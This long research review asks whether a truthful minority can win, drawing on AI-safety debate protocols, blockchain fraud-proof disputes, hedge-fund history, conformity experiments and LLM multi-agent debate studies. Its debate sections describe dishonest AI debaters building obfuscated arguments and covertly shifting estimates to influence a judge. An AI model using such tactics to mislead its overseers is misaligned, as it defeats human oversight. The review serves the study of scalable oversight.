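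| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Until then, the judge only had to check Alice's additions. Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the numbers up to a billion would take about 30 splits. A thousand other agents could have endorsed Alice's count without affecting the outcome, because the judge never relies on endorsements.

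Bob needs to expose only one flaw, even if Alice has made many arguments. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose points for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues make an exception for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence. Debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

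### What the theorem covers

Irving and colleagues prove a general result by replacing the human judge with a fast computer program. On its own, the program can solve only fairly easy problems. With one adviser, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check. With two opposing debaters, it can settle every yes-or-no problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, even if solving them would take an astronomically long time.

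The proof uses the fact that every such problem is equivalent to asking whether the first player in a game can win however the second player replies. Alice, who moves first, and Bob play the game once, and the judge checks who won. Alice can force a win if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no. Similarly, an amateur can judge which of two professional Go players is probably better by watching one game and counting the score.

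The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who believed that 15 was prime would rule for Alice. Irving and colleagues describe the theorem as only an analogy for debates before human judges, who may favour arguments that support what they already believe.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of debate in which Alice writes out the result of every basic logical step in a computation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads that step's location, result and two inputs. For a computation of a million steps, that comes to about 23 bits (yes-or-no answers). For every problem that debate can efficiently settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

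### What the honest side has to spend

Both results limit the judge's work but not the debaters'. To know which half of a range to dispute, Bob has to know how many primes it contains, and no computer could count them in a range of numbers with hundreds of digits. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit an opponent's limited computing power. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but finding them is far harder. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but neither debater knows which.

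Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong but neither can easily find the flaw. Suppose that an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater doesn't know which one, the judge has to check 950 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. The dishonest debater can also claim that a long, correct argument contains a hidden mistake. In either case, nearly every step that the judge checks will be true.

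The factoring example is easy to spot, and Barnes and Christiano do not expect it to cause trouble in practice. The physics questions they had people debate were more worrying, because for every one they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. The dishonest debater picks a related statement that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. He argues that the statement is true and supports his answer, then defends it with another such statement, and so on. If his answer is wrong, his argument soon contains many false statements, and it is hard to tell which they are.

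Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power.

### Protocols that limit this cost

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids obfuscation by making debaters write out their whole argument in steps that a person could check. They prove that the honest debater can then win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is, so a person would assess the same small number of sentences for a ten-page legal contract as for a thousand-page one.

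But writing everything out may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short in a form an AI system can follow may be far too long in a form a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem for human experts, who often have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer that they could not justify step by step to a layperson in a reasonable time.

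*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that examine only part of an argument, but changes Bob's task. Alice divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

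Suppose Alice offers ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she repeats the trick at the next level, his estimate is off by at most one point. Bob only has to avoid estimates that Alice could show to be wrong, which he can do without finding the flaw.

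The protocol guarantees that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob wins on average over many questions with comparable computing effort. It also guarantees that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can answer all of her own smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims barely affect the conclusion. A version from July 2026 corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability differently.

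Both guarantees have limits. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Alice will also lose with a correct argument if it is too fragile, so a truthful minority might lose if its case depends on every step of a long argument being correct.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses immediately, or picks one of her smaller claims to dispute. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 research papers are correct and support it, and Alice names 66 that she says qualify. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob then has at least a one in four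 chance of exposing a false statement if he picks one of the 66 at random. If Alice had named only 50 papers, a single mistake would overturn her conclusion, and Bob could object that her argument was too fragile.

Suppose each of the 99 statements rests on another 99 in the same way, and each of those on 99 more. If Alice's claim is false, each run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing her, so about 190 runs would expose her with 95% probability. Checking every statement at the lowest level instead would take almost a million checks.

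Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same argument if it uses people's judgements but assumes nothing about how they reach them.

### Room for other aims

A debater that argues for the right answer may still have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that there are often many ways to win with true statements. A debater can choose which facts to mention and how to frame and order them, and use those choices to influence the judge on another matter.

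They demonstrate this with a form of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain human judgements. Alice estimates a probability at each step, and Bob can object to an estimate. If errors in the steps carry over to the conclusion without growing, the judge upholds an objection only when the estimate seems off by at least one part in 600. Alice can safely shift her estimates up or down by less than that to convey information about an unrelated question. Each shift conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

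The same example shows that a fixed number of human judgements can still be very large. In the proof, the judge collects about 20 million judgements on the disputed step to detect an error of one part in 600.

Holland and colleagues suggest also checking for small errors that persist over several steps. This gives the judge more work and limits only the strategy they studied. A truthful minority can therefore win a debate through an advocate that is also trying to influence the judge about something else.

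### Disputes on blockchains

Some financial systems already rely on one honest party to defeat any number of false claims. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, can run programs, but running them there is expensive. Arbitrum One therefore processes transactions elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum, which accepts each result unless someone disputes it in time. Such systems are called optimistic rollups, and the people who check their results are called validators.

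*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) traces the method for settling disputes to work by Canetti and colleagues on refereed computation, in which a referee with little computing power decides between parties who disagree about a long calculation. The method works much like the debate about primes. *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute between Daria, who has posted a result, and Charlie, who says it is wrong. Daria posts the state of the calculation at its midpoint, and Charlie disputes one of the two halves. They then repeat this on the disputed half. Ten rounds reduce a calculation of 1,024 steps to a single step, which Ethereum then checks directly.

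Real disputes can be much longer, up to 2^69 steps according to Arbitrum's documentation, but an honest party still has to post no more than about 60 transactions.

Each side has a clock that runs only during its turn, as in chess, and a side that runs out of time loses. The honest side's moves normally take a few hours altogether, but an attacker might keep them off Ethereum for a while. Alvarez and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this for about a week in total, so each clock allows slightly longer than that. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that the major rollups use a period of roughly seven days.

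Anyone who posts a result has to put down a deposit, and loses it if the result is false. On Arbitrum One, the deposit is 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $9.2 million at the price used in Arbitrum's documentation. Opening the later stages of a dispute requires further deposits of 555 and 79 ether. Honest parties get their deposits back and can be reimbursed for their costs from the money confiscated from the losers.

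### How false claims use up money and time

An attacker can pay for many false claims under different names, so the honest side may run out of money before it has refuted them all. Running the disputes one after another reduces the cost but takes longer. Arbitrum's original system limited each party to one dispute at a time, which let attackers delay the outcome. One attacker posts a false result while nine accomplices back the correct one. The accomplices challenge the false result before any honest party can, and each loses on purpose as slowly as possible. With ten deposits, attackers could cause a delay of about 20 clock periods, or 20 weeks. Arbitrum therefore allowed only approved parties to take part.

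BoLD, which replaced that system, makes each party commit in advance to every intermediate state of the calculation as well as the final result. Someone who backs the correct result can no longer lose by defending it badly. Honest parties can also continue each other's work without trusting each other, so they need to back the correct result only once. However many false claims there are, honest parties can dispute them all at the same time and finish within two clock periods.

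The honest side still has to pay for those disputes. Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, gives a formula for a simplified version of BoLD. If the attacker has *T* ether, the deposit is *B* and refuting one claim costs *P*, the honest side needs at most

(T/B) × P + B

The first part is the cost of refuting every false claim the attacker can afford, and the second is the honest side's deposit. The table uses Shoup's figures of 3 million ether for *T* and 1.3 ether for *P*.

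| Deposit (ether) | False claims the attacker can afford | Ether the honest side needs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150,000 | 195,020 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 19,700 |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,950 |
| 20,000 | 150 | 20,195 |

A small deposit makes false claims cheap, while a large one is hard for the honest side to afford. At the best deposit, if the attacker's money quadruples, the honest side needs only twice as much. The version of BoLD on Arbitrum One is less favourable to the honest side. Arbitrum estimates that attackers must spend $6.46 for every $1 that the defence costs, so an attack costing $100 million would take about $15.5 million to defeat. Honest parties can pool their money to pay for this, but Nehab and colleagues warn that an attacker with about 6.5 times the honest side's funds could win and take everything held on the chain.

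Their own design, Dave, reduces the cost by making claims compete in a tournament. The resources the honest side needs then grow only with the logarithm of what the attacker loses, but disputes can take longer. Shoup calculates that with the 3-ether deposit Nehab and colleagues suggest, one false claim could add 1.75 days to the usual one-week wait. Under the simplified BoLD, false claims add at most a few hours in total, however many there are, unless the attacker can also keep honest moves off Ethereum.

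*BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) proposes using the winnings from one round of disputes to pay for the next. An honest party that can afford only one dispute at first might then handle two, four and eight in the following rounds, and defeat 1,000 challengers in ten rounds. The reverse happens in Shleifer and Vishny's model, where arbitrageurs lose funding before they are proved right.

An attacker could also pay to keep honest moves off Ethereum until time runs out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that the honest side would need at least $12 million to be safe from an attacker with $10 billion, unless the rules were changed to make this kind of censorship harder.

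Validity proofs can avoid most of these costs. A validity proof is a short certificate that a whole calculation is correct, and Ethereum can check it directly. Producing one for every result would be expensive, so Shoup proposes doing so only after about ten false claims have appeared. The honest side would then need at most 1.8 ether, however many more false claims followed, compared with almost 4,000 in the best row of the table.

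### What one honest agent needs

The guarantee that one honest party is enough leaves largely unspecified how much that party must be able to spend. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing challenge bonds in Arbitrum BoLD* states that the guarantee applies under BoLD only if at least one honest party has not exhausted its resources. Nehab and colleagues define "one honest player" as a quantity of resources rather than a person.

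That party must also be paying attention. If false claims are rare, checking seldom earns anything, and each validator may leave the checking to the others. Arbitrum's documentation calls this the verifier's dilemma. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests to make sure validators are checking. An honest validator has costs even if it never faces a dispute. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Reimbursing honest party service fees in Arbitrum BoLD* notes that a locked deposit earns no return. At the annual rate of 3% to 4% that Arbitrum uses as a guide, 3,600 ether would otherwise earn 108 to 144 ether a year.

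Applying these designs to other groups of AI agents is an inference, but the conditions are similar. Suppose that nine agents say a program works and a tenth says it does not. If the tenth can name an input on which the program fails, an overseer can run the program on that input to check. The tenth agent wins because it had the resources to find the input, one test can settle the dispute, and the computer running the test does not depend on anyone's opinion. If the overseer instead asked a model that shared the majority's mistake, narrowing the dispute would not help. A disagreement about next year's election is even harder to settle. A judge can check the facts and arithmetic behind each forecast, but the agents may agree on those and still disagree about the probability.

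## Evidence from people: markets and small groups

Informed traders bet against a wrong price in Shleifer and Vishny's model, but in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model they may profit from a bubble by staying invested. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) looked at what 53 hedge fund managers did between 1998 and 2000.

### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel focused on the 20% of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales. These technology stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of 2000.

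Most of the hedge funds' money supported the bubble. In the third quarter of 1999, the funds raised the share of technology stocks in their portfolios from 16% to 29%, while those stocks' share of the market rose only from 14% to 17%. The managers' official reports omit bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also examined the funds' returns. These rose and fell with technology stocks, which suggests that the funds were not making unreported bets against them.

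The managers' timing suggests that they had noticed the bubble. On average, they held 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and less after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, although luck could explain some of this because the data cover only three years.

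Two of the largest managers took opposite approaches. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management sold almost all its technology stocks in 1999. George Soros's firm, which ran the Quantum Fund, expected a crash too early that year, then raised technology stocks from less than 20% of its stock holdings to about 60% in a single quarter. Quantum attracted new money. Tiger raised its notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but investors still withdrew about a quarter of its Jaguar fund's assets in the last three months of 1999. Robertson announced the fund's liquidation in March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall. Quantum lost money in the crash and its manager resigned, but the fund survived.

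Tiger ran out of funding before falling prices confirmed its view, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Quantum had the money to bet against the bubble but expected to earn more by joining it. These two cases don't show how common either outcome was, and Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete withdrawal data for only these two of the five largest managers. Omega Advisors, another of the five, held few technology stocks, as Tiger did, and survived. The evidence also doesn't show that hedge funds could have ended the bubble by acting together. The largest rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion.

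### Long-Term Capital Management

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was better protected from withdrawals than Tiger because its investors had to commit their money for at least three years. The bond trader John Meriwether founded LTCM, and its partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes.

One of LTCM's trades involved Royal Dutch and Shell, two companies that shared the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40. Their share prices should have kept a fixed ratio too, but in 1997 Royal Dutch was about 8% too expensive by this measure. As MacKenzie explains in *Arbitrage*, LTCM sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares and bought Shell, expecting a change in British tax law to narrow the gap. During the 1998 crisis, the gap instead widened, at times to more than 17%. It closed in spring 2001.

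Suppose a trader had bought $100 of Shell at the start and sold short the equivalent Royal Dutch shares for $108. If Shell's price stayed the same, he would have been down $9 when the gap reached 17% and up $8 when it closed, before financing costs. If he could not cover the $9 loss, he would have had to exit the trade before it became profitable.

LTCM held many trades of this kind, mostly with borrowed money. According to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, the fund had about $30 of debt for every $1 of capital at the end of 1997, partly because it had just returned money to investors without reducing its trades. At that ratio, a 1% fall in the value of its assets would cost it almost a third of its capital.

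The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) expected its variety of trades to protect it. The correlations between them had typically been 0.1 or less, and LTCM had cautiously assumed 0.3. In August 1998 they rose to about 0.7, and LTCM lost 44% of its capital in one month. MacKenzie attributes much of this to imitation. Other firms had copied LTCM's strategy or found the same opportunities independently. When losses from Russia's default that month forced some of them to sell, prices moved against the others, and many of them sold too.

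On 2 September, Meriwether told investors that the opportunities were among the best LTCM had ever seen and asked for more capital. News of the losses spread at once and made LTCM's position worse. The banks on the other side of its trades could demand more security as prices moved against it. Few people were trading, so the banks had some freedom to decide what the current prices were, and chose ones unfavourable to LTCM. This cost it around $1 billion on one group of trades alone.

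Fourteen banks and brokers then put in $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. They had sold its positions and recovered their money by the end of 1999, more than a year before the gap between Royal Dutch and Shell closed.

LTCM's failure shows that locking in investors is not enough if lenders and trading partners can still demand money before a trade pays off. It also shows that informed traders may not be independent of one another, since using the same good method exposed them to the same forced sales.

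How much these limits contributed to the failure is less certain. A 1999 report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, called excessive borrowing the main policy issue. MacKenzie replies that LTCM borrowed about as heavily as the five largest investment banks, and that borrowing explains why it was vulnerable but not why prices moved as they did. For example, the gap between two interest rates widened by 0.40 percentage points in Britain, where LTCM had bet that it would narrow, but by only 0.06 points in France, where LTCM had bet that it would widen. This fits MacKenzie's account, but one crisis is not enough to cleanly separate the effects of imitation, borrowing and general panic. LTCM is also a famous failure, so its case doesn't show how often informed traders fail.

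### Shocking prices at random

Case studies of manipulation cannot show what prices would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, therefore ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction site whose users could convert their winnings into charitable donations. They randomly chose whether to bet each price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or leave it alone. The bets contained no information, so well-informed traders had reason to reverse them.

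Traders only partly closed the gap between the raised and lowered prices. The average gap started at 10 points and fell to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The table shows which markets recovered fastest in the first week.

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap closed, with the feature | Share closed, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
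| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the first difference was significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random. Still, the result for Metaculus makes sense, because Metaculus gave traders an estimate that did not depend on Manifold's price. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a price never recovers if traders base their beliefs entirely on it.

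The rewards for correcting these prices were tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where a five-point move would have cost more than about $2. A follow-up in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars had similar results, but the average bet was only about $16. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how quickly traders would correct a price when large profits were available.

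Most traders also waited a long time for their reward, since only 46 of the 817 markets had settled after 60 days. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses in a 1998 study, the effect vanished within about 20 minutes. Races settle quickly, which may have helped, but Camerer also cancelled the bets before the race, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

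### The few traders who move prices

In *Price formation in field prediction markets*, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used Kyle's model to develop a way to identify informed traders from their trades alone. According to Galanis's *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), these traders were a small minority, only they earned the profits that the theory predicts for informed traders, and markets with them forecast better than markets without them. The informed traders may have chosen questions that were easier to forecast, so their presence may not explain the whole difference.

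A larger study by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues suggests something similar. It examined 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a prediction market that uses real money. The Jerusalem Post reports that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the correct outcome. They had this influence without anyone having to identify them in advance.

But even when traders are informed, market prices can leave out much of what they know. Galanis also describes a 2021 study by Page and Siemroth of 664 experimental markets, in which prices reflected almost all the public information but less than half of the traders' private information.

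Weighting forecasts by past accuracy can give better forecasters more influence without a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* compared a prediction market with polls in which people stated probabilities and were scored for accuracy. The market beat a plain average of the poll forecasts, but polls of teams beat the market after the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for systematic over- or underconfidence. Because the study combined these adjustments, the gain cannot be attributed to past records alone. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying the best forecasters, and recommended relying on small groups of them.

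### When one correct member is enough

In a discussion, a correct minority has to persuade the others. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and colleagues studied how many correct members this takes. Under a rule they called "truth wins", the group gives the right answer if at least one member has it. Under "truth-supported wins", at least two members must have it, because the others will not accept it from one person.

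If each of five members would independently find the right answer with probability *p*, the group is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^5 under "truth wins", where one correct member is enough. Under "truth-supported wins", where at least two are needed, that probability is lower by 5p(1 − p)^4, the chance that exactly one member is right.

| Each member's chance of being right | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority wins |
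|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 16% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% | 68% |

The best-fitting rule depends on how easily a member can demonstrate the answer. Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrating an answer in 1986. The group must agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are wrong must be able to recognise the right answer, and the member who is right must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it. Groups solving mathematical problems came close to the "truth wins" rule. On verbal analogies, where the right answer is harder to prove, Laughlin and John Adamopoulos (1980) found that a correct member of a six-person group usually needed the support of a second correct member.

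Groups can do much better than individuals on a logic puzzle. Four cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose the vowel alone or the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) found that 9% of people solved this alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If groups succeeded only when at least one member could solve the puzzle alone, as the "truth wins" model assumes, about 40% would have succeeded. Discussion therefore probably also helped some groups find an answer that no member would have found alone.

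Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) tested whether such groups follow their most confident member. They found that good arguments mattered more than confidence and often persuaded people who had been sure of a wrong answer.

The majority usually wins when no such proof is available. In Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's 1966 study of American juries, the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times out of ten.

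### Allies and consistent minorities

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who answered alone were almost never wrong. But when everyone else in the group, all of them Asch's accomplices, gave the same wrong answer aloud, the real participants agreed with them 37% of the time, though about a quarter of participants never did.

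Participants gave the wrong answer 4% of the time against one opponent, 14% against two and 32% against three, but larger majorities had little further effect. A single ally who gave the right answer cut errors to about a quarter of their usual level. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer also reduced errors, so part of the benefit came from breaking the majority's unanimity.

Rod Bond and Peter Smith (1996) reviewed 133 experiments like Asch's and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. However, Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. Paying participants for correct answers lowered the rate to 25%, but most of the conformity remained.

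Serge Moscovici and colleagues (1969) reversed the arrangement by placing two accomplices among four real participants. The group looked at blue slides, and the accomplices called them green. The real participants also said green 8% of the time when the accomplices did so on every slide, but only about 1% of the time when the accomplices did so on two thirds of them.

A consistent minority can therefore have some influence, but in this experiment the minority was wrong and most participants resisted it. Consistency makes a minority more persuasive whether or not it is right. Wendy Wood and colleagues confirmed in a 1994 review that consistent minorities have more influence, mainly on what people say in private or on related questions. Attempts to replicate some of Moscovici's later work on colour perception had mixed results. In later experiments on tipping points, committed minorities changed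 a whole group's convention, but those conventions had no correct answer.

### Facts that only one member knows

A group can also fail when nobody has the right answer at first but its members together know enough to find it. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. In an experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), groups of four chose among three candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points and four bad ones. In one version, every member knew all four bad points but only two of the good ones, and each member knew a different two.

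When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided it among the members, only 18% did, although the members could have pooled it all by talking.

One reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each person in a group of four has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member comes up 40% of the time, and a fact known to all four comes up 87% of the time. People also tend to discount new facts that conflict with the choice they already prefer, so sharing the information does not always solve the problem. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups with full information.

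Page and Siemroth found a similar imbalance in markets, where prices reflected public information better than private information. The causes are probably different. Group members can explain a private fact directly, which traders cannot do through their orders, but they may gain nothing by mentioning it.

Groups seem more likely to find the right answer when they believe it can be proved. Stasser and Dennis Stewart (1992) gave groups a murder mystery and divided the clues among the members. They told some groups that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that they might have to judge who was most likely. About two thirds of the first set of groups found the culprit, compared with about a third of the second, although both had the same evidence.

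### Settlement and demonstration

Evidence from both markets and small groups suggests that a minority's size matters less than whether it can show that it is right. A demonstration can change minds immediately, as in the card puzzle. Settlement can help a correct minority without persuading anyone, but only if the minority still has resources when settlement comes. Tiger and LTCM had neither a proof that would satisfy the people funding them nor a settlement date close enough to save them.

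Asch's experiment tests this explanation, because people gave in to the group even though they could see the correct answer. They had no ruler to settle the disagreement about the lines, and they had to contradict the group aloud. When Asch let participants write their answers privately, they made far fewer errors. Even when an answer is easy to see, a group may therefore need a check that everyone accepts, or a way for members to report the answer without pressure.

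This conclusion comes from comparing different studies, not from an experiment that varied group size, settlement and demonstrability together. Applying it to AI agents is a further inference. Language models may not share people's fear of embarrassment, so an ally might help them less, or for a different reason. But an agent that judges an answer by counting how many others gave it would have much the same difficulty as Manifold's traders had when the market price was their only estimate.

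## Experiments: a correct AI agent outnumbered in debate and voting

Groups of people often accept a single member's correct answer to a puzzle when that answer can be proved. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested language models on similar problems, using logic puzzles whose answers an agent can check by reasoning alone.

Every player in these puzzles is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents must work out each player's role from the players' statements. In a small example, exactly one of three players is a spy. Violet says that the number of spies is odd, Uma says that Violet is lying, and Xavier says that exactly one of Violet and himself is a knave. Violet's statement is true, so she is not a knave. If Xavier were a knave, his statement would be true, and if he were a knight, it would be false.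 He must therefore be the spy, which makes Violet the knight and Uma the knave.

The real puzzles had four to nine players. Teams of three or four models first solved each puzzle separately. They then discussed one player at a time and revised their solutions after each discussion. At the end they voted on each player's role, and GPT-5 decided any role that had no majority.

### Debate rescued many outvoted solutions

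The table shows how often the group and the average agent got every role right.

| Players in the puzzle | Group, before debate | Group, after debate | Average agent, before | Average agent, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17% | 69% | 35% | 77% |
| 6 | 6% | 47% | 27% | 56% |
| 8 | 3% | 36% | 23% | 45% |

Before the debate, the groups did worse than their average member, which suggests that many correct agents were outvoted. The averages give a minimum number. On the four-player puzzles, a team of three produced about 106 fully correct solutions per 100 puzzles. The vote was right on 17 of those puzzles, which account for at most 52 of the correct solutions. At least 54 others must come from puzzles that the vote got wrong, each with only one correct agent, because two would have carried the vote. So on at least 54% of the puzzles, one agent had the full solution and lost the first vote.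 After the debate, the groups were wrong on only 31% of the puzzles, so they must have recovered at least two fifths of those cases.

This is strong evidence that a truthful minority of one can prevail, even though Estornell and Liu's theorems predict that repeated answers eventually displace the others. GPT-5's tie-breaking may have raised the groups' scores, but it cannot explain why the individual agents improved so much. A more serious problem is that the agents revised their solutions after every discussion, and Wu and colleagues had no comparison team whose members revised alone, so some of the gain may have come from having more attempts.

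Teams that began without a clear majority ended with about 8.5 percentage points more of the roles right than teams that began with one, after controlling for initial accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. A strong agent that started in the minority made the team less likely to agree but had no clear effect on final accuracy.

### What the 3.6% measures

Wu and colleagues also compared each agent's answer about a player before and after the team discussed that player. Agents that began in a correct majority were still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority ended up right 34.4% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% for GPT-5 mini and 3.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one of its teams.

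These three low figures come from agents that started out wrong. The 3.6% therefore measures how rarely a weak model left a mistaken majority that it already belonged to. It does not cover correct agents facing a wrong majority, although He and colleagues cite it as a sign that agents abandon correct judgements to conform. On that situation, Wu and colleagues report only that agents were better at keeping a correct minority answer than at correcting a wrong one.

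They attribute the low figures to majority pressure. This may be partly right, especially since the transcripts that agents read labelled the majority's answer on each earlier player the "consensus". But a weak model may also stay wrong because it cannot solve the puzzle. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same model another attempt without showing it the other answers.

Wu and colleagues also had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the agents' arguments. Agents that followed sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that did not were right less than 55% of the time. However, this link between good reasoning and right answers is partly circular, because DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct solution and told to count a correct decision towards the highest rating.

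### Correct answers lost in debate

Wynn and colleagues tested debates on everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). Several of their teams combined GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of their three models, with two copies of a weaker one.

| Test | GPT-4o-mini alone | With two Llama-3.1-8B, before and after debate | With two Mistral-7B, before and after debate |
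|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 74.8% | 66.2%, then 64.4% | 62.4%, then 59.4% |
| MMLU | 82.6% | 65.0%, then 68.0% | 65.8%, then 58.8% |
| GSM8K | 93.2% | 88.4%, then 92.8% | 90.2%, then 87.8% |

Debate helped on two of the three tests when the weaker models were Llama, and on none when they were Mistral. In every case the group did worse than GPT-4o-mini alone. Debate lowered accuracy for all ten team compositions on CommonsenseQA and for seven on MMLU, but raised it for six on GSM8K. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, although the pattern fits the idea that discussion works best where an agent can prove its answer.

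Agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. This resembles Asch's experiments, in which people conformed less when they had an ally, but the difficulty of the questions could also explain it. An agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer on a hard question, where it may also be less sure of that answer.

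Promising models points did not stop them from abandoning correct answers. The idea came from research on political surveys, in which small payments for accuracy reduced partisan answers. Survey respondents received real money, but the models only read about points, so the result is weak evidence about models that developers train to be right in debates.

### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with self-correction, which the earlier studies had not done. They ran teams of ten copies of one small model for three rounds on difficult mathematics (GSM-Hard) and difficult academic questions (MMLU-Hard). In debate, each agent read the answers and reasoning of the other nine, while in self-correction it saw only its own previous answer and tried again.

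| Model and test | Correct answers lost in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Team accuracy, debate | Team accuracy, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 6.9% | 18.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 70.0% | 10.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
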